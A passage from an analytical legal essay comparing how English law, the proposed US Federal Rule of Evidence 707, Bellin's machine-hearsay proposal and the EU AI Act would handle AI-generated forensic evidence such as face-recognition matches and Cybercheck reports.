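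The government seems to have planned to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases, and keep the presumption. Lord Arbuthnot welcomed the minister's engagement but said the plan left an "absurdity" in place. Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a computer error could make their case without "proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged". She called the plan a quick fix and asked for a more careful review of the presumption, partly because AI systems can produce plausible but false information.

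Keir Starmer's government, which issued the call for evidence, left office in 2026. The official page still says that a summary of the responses will follow "in due course".

### What English law would have required

The presumption would not have required anyone to give reasons in the American cases. It would have left the Cybercheck defendants worse off, because they would have needed evidence of a fault in software they could not examine. English police and prosecutors have separate duties to disclose material that helps the defence, but the Liam Allan case showed that those duties depend on someone recognising that the material matters.

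Section 69 might have kept out the first Cybercheck report on Phillip Mendoza, because a police employee had typed the wrong date, which arguably counts as improper use. It probably would not have kept out the second report if a witness had testified that the computer was running normally, because a computer can run a worthless method without malfunctioning.

This limitation is even bigger with face recognition. A search that ranks an innocent lookalike first has worked as its designers intended, so proof that the computer was operating properly would not have helped Robert Dillon. A useful reform would have to make courts consider whether the method is reliable for the purpose, which is closer to the American approach.

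### Daubert and the missing expert

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made federal trial judges responsible for checking that an expert's method is reliable. It suggested five things to consider: whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now sets out the basic test. The party calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions:

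1. It will help the judge or jury.
2. It rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. It applies those methods reliably to the case.

Judges can use such a test against experts who rely on AI without understanding it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel that drafts changes to the federal rules, collected several examples for its May meeting. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a patent case, a damages expert could not explain how a commercial tool had calculated its scores, and the judge excluded his testimony. In *Matter of Weber*, a dispute over a trust in a New York state court, an expert had checked his figures with Microsoft's Copilot but couldn't remember what he had typed. The court entered the same question into Copilot repeatedly and got a different answer each time.

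Rule 702 applies to experts, so it may not apply when a police officer only reads out what a program concluded. The judge may then require only authentication, meaning enough evidence that the item is what the party says it is. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman tested an Apple tracking device on an envelope to her brother, then put it in an envelope addressed to herself and followed it to the home of a man whom prosecutors accused of stealing mail. The appeals court accepted her evidence even though she could not explain how the device worked.

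That seems a sensible result for a common device with a simple function. But her trial run tested the device on a single sample, and nobody should accept so little validation for a program that compares faces or interprets DNA.

### What Rule 707 would require

The committee began studying AI in 2023 and published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. The rule covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have applied to the same conclusion from a human witness. A judge could admit such evidence "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702(a)-(d)", the four conditions listed above. The rule exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

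Neither sentence requires an explanation. In a note accompanying the rule, the committee wrote that if nobody can explain a process, the court should usually find that the party offering it has not shown it to be reliable. The party could overcome this by describing how the model was trained and showing, for instance through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. An explanation would then be only one way to prove reliability, which is closer to the position of Juan Durán and his colleagues than to the right to interpretable models that Brandon Garrett and Cynthia Rudin want.

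After the comment period, the committee rewrote the rule to apply to "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence and dropped the exemption for simple instruments (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The new version requires reasonable notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence".

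Under that phrase, the expert would explain why the judge should trust the output, not how the model weighed each feature, so it does not create a right to an explanation of the model itself. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the revised note, good test results can still make up for a process that nobody can explain.

Some questions in the revised note also come closer to what a defendant needs. Under the note, judges should consider what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether the other side has had access to it. The defence should also receive enough information about how and why the process works, including the kind it would get about a human expert's conclusion.

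### The Justice Department and the federal defenders

The committee received 59 comments on the published rule. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Several opponents thought it would make AI evidence easier to admit. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, called this a misconception, because the rule would add a requirement where there might currently be none. But Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers, reasonably complained that the original text allowed machine opinions without an expert, and that only the note warned that this would rarely work.

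In a letter of February 13, 2026, the Justice Department argued that Rule 707 was unnecessary and would rarely apply. It said that Rule 702 already covers machine output that needs an expert, and that Rule 707 wouldn't apply to output that doesn't need one, such as security footage, toll records or the contents of a phone. The department said it had seen only "a handful of anecdotal cases" and no real evidence that existing rules had failed.

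The department also warned about the burden on parties. A machine has no list of qualifications or past testimony to disclose, and a party using another company's tool may be unable to obtain the training data. A crime laboratory that won a challenge to its software would have to defend it again against the next defendant. If a laboratory lost anywhere in the country, other defendants would be encouraged to cite that ruling.

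In written testimony of January 15, Nicole Owens, head of the federal defenders' office in Idaho, had already answered the argument about need. She said prosecutors were introducing the output of analytical tools through police witnesses and records custodians who had not designed or tested the tools and could not explain them. Trial judges often rule on such evidence without writing an opinion, so a search of published cases would miss most of these disputes. She also stressed that the rule would not force companies to reveal their source code.

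Owens has the better argument about the gap. The department assumes that a judge will notice when a police officer is presenting what amounts to expert evidence, and will then insist on an expert. Some judges will, but Rule 702 doesn't clearly require them to when nobody offers expert testimony. Her written testimony doesn't name any cases, though, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The two sides' positions on phones were closer than they appear in their letters. The department pointed out that every federal appeals court to consider the question had admitted data extracted with Cellebrite, a widely used phone-copying program, without an expert witness. At the committee's May meeting, Owens agreed that a plain copy of a phone may not need one. She was concerned about AI tools that look for patterns or infer relationships in the copied data. The British government proposed a similar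 distinction.

The department's objection to independent testing is less convincing. It wrote that a general test by a university would be "meaningless" because each laboratory has to validate software with its own equipment and staff. Laboratories do need to do their own validation, and Paul Caneiro's lawyers made a similar point about Bode's use of STRmix. But an outside test can still reveal software faults that would affect every laboratory, so courts have good reason to want both.

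### From May to December 2026

On May 7, the committee considered three new drafts. The least strict usually required an expert to establish that the evidence was reliable, the second always required one, and the strictest also required an expert at trial for the defence to cross-examine. Members preferred the second draft. They decided unanimously not to publish it yet and to discuss it with lawyers and technical experts in the autumn. Furman reported this to the committee's parent body, which met on June 3 and 4, and recommended no action on the rule for now.

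Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, wrote that the advisers had agreed to "dramatically delay action". The survey in the headline covered deepfakes (convincing fakes made with AI), not the reliability of forensic tools. Of the 931 judges who responded, 15 had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake. The committee is considering a separate rule for such claims and may publish both rules together.

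The autumn discussion was meant to settle whether either rule was necessary and, if so, how to write it, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* reports that the committee scheduled its meeting for October 15 in Boston. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project because of concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI.

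Rule 707 is therefore still a draft. The parent committee next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. Even a rule published in the summer of 2026 could have taken effect on December 1, 2028 at the earliest, so on the usual timetable Rule 707 is unlikely to apply before the end of 2029.

### Bellin's hearsay rule for machines

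Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes a different way to close the same gap in a forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). Bellin thinks American evidence rules are mostly adequate for AI, since experts already have to show that their tools are reliable. But no rule squarely stops a victim or a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

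If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would usually prevent the officer from repeating it in court as proof of guilt. The jury couldn't see the neighbour answer questions, so it would have no good way to judge whether he was lying or mistaken. The federal definition of hearsay covers only statements by people. Bellin would extend the definition to statements by AI, which would make those statements inadmissible unless an exception applied.

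The committee had considered hearsay law a poor fit for AI. Furman noted that the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker in court, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin replies that hearsay law also has well-developed exceptions for deciding which statements to admit, and he considers them surprisingly well suited to AI.

One advantage of his proposal is that a judge could stop the officer from quoting ChatGPT without holding a hearing on how it works. But the exceptions developed around human habits and motives. The exception for routine business records, for example, exists partly because businesses have reasons to keep accurate accounts. An AI company can keep regular records of unreliable results, so courts would still need some way to check error rates.

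### What American law would have required

None of these rules would have required reasons before the face recognition arrests. The Federal Rules of Evidence largely don't apply when a judge decides whether to issue an arrest warrant, and police can use hearsay to obtain one. Dillon never went to trial, where a prosecutor might have offered the "93% match" as evidence. The federal rules also don't bind state courts, although many states copy them.

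In his memorandum on Rule 707, Capra mentions *Gatlin v. Welle*, in which a man sued over his arrest and detention in St. Louis after a false face match. A judge let him proceed with his claim that the police department had failed to train its officers. Capra writes that the case concerns the same problem as Rule 707, since officers used a dubious program that they did not understand. However, the rule could not have prevented the arrest. It would apply if a prosecutor wanted a jury to hear about a match from an officer who had merely "pressed the button".

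Rule 707 might even encourage prosecutors not to present face searches in court, because a prosecutor who relied only on witnesses, as in Francisco Arteaga's case, would not have to prove anything about the software. Arteaga won access to information about the search through disclosure rules instead.

In the Cybercheck cases, the existing test already offered some protection. Requests for *Daubert* hearings in the Mendoza and Cerna cases did not lead to an explanation of the method, but prosecutors withdrew the reports in both cases. This protection works only if the defence asks for it, and Adarus Black's lawyers did not. A rule for evidence without an expert would probably not have applied, because the company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified. Bellin's proposal is also aimed at non-expert witnesses.

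The questions in the revised note would have been particularly useful against Cybercheck. A judge who asked what records the system kept, and whether anyone could reproduce its output, would quickly have learned that the company had not saved its source data. Judges can already ask these questions under Rule 702, but a written list would make them more likely to do so.

### High-risk policing in the EU

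The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems before and during use. It places duties on providers, which develop the systems or have them developed, and on deployers, which use them. It doesn't determine what evidence a court may hear.

The Act bans some policing practices outright, including building face databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security footage. For other uses, the strictest duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An annex lists them, including these:

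- identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features
- assessing whether someone is at risk of becoming a victim of crime
- lie detectors and similar tools
- evaluating the reliability of evidence in an investigation or prosecution
- assessing whether someone will offend or reoffend, where the assessment doesn't rely solely on profiling or personality traits
- profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime

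Another entry covers AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law. It is less clear how the list applies to forensic laboratories. A program that calculates a likelihood ratio from DNA could be seen as evaluating the reliability of evidence or as producing the evidence. There may also be disputes about whether older statistical software counts as AI under the Act.

### Transparency and human oversight

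Providers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. Their instructions, which are mainly for the police rather than suspects, must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people.

High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs. For remote face identification, the log must record when each search took place, which database the system used, the input that led to a match and who checked the result. The Act doesn't require the log to include every candidate and score, which Arteaga's lawyers had good reason to want.

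The Act requires that people be able to oversee these systems, understand their limits and overrule them, and it specifically mentions automation bias. Two competent people must separately verify a remote identification before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can exempt the police if lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate. Police also cannot make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a search of recorded images.

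The face-matching experiments suggest that human review is a weak safeguard. Two reviewers may catch more errors than one, but if both compare the same blurred face with the same lookalike, they could easily make the same mistake.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 lets individuals ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of the decision. It applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of almost any of the high-risk systems in the annex, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

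Smith might learn from an explanation under Article 86 that a program compared his face with a security image, that two officers checked the result, and that police arrested him because of the match and a witness's identification. Article 86 doesn't entitle him to know how the program calculated the score, or to see the source code, the candidate list or the validation data. He has to request the explanation, and the right applies only once a decision has been made. EU and national law can restrict the right, which could matter a great deal in a confidential investigation.

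The Act's bans have applied since February 2, 2025. The main duties for the high-risk uses listed above were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the date to December 2, 2027. High-risk systems that were already on the market and meant for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply. The delay does not cover Article 86, but that article depends on the high-risk classification, so it may be of little practical use before December 2027.

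### What the AI Act would have required

If these duties had applied in Florida, Dillon would have had a much better chance of getting reasons, though probably not before his arrest. The log would have identified the database and the image behind the match, both of which were still unclear when he sued. The ban on decisions based solely on a search might not have protected him, because the police could have cited the manager's choice in the photo lineup as additional evidence.

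Article 86 also seems to be written for cases in which one organisation both uses the system and makes the decision. In Dillon's case, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which supplied the search result, could argue that it had not decided to arrest anyone, and the Jacksonville Beach police could argue that they had not deployed the system. A court might reject both arguments, but the wording allows them. Kimberlee Williams would have had even more difficulty relying on Article 86, because most of the police involved didn't know that her name came from a face search.

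Cybercheck would probably have counted as high-risk, because EU law treats automated analysis of a person's location or movements as profiling. Global Intelligence would have had to document how the system worked, build in automatic logging and state its accuracy in the instructions. If a police department had used a report to arrest someone, it would have had to explain the report's role on request. But the Act lets providers in this category assess their own compliance, so the company could still have been the only one to check its accuracy figures before the police relied on them.
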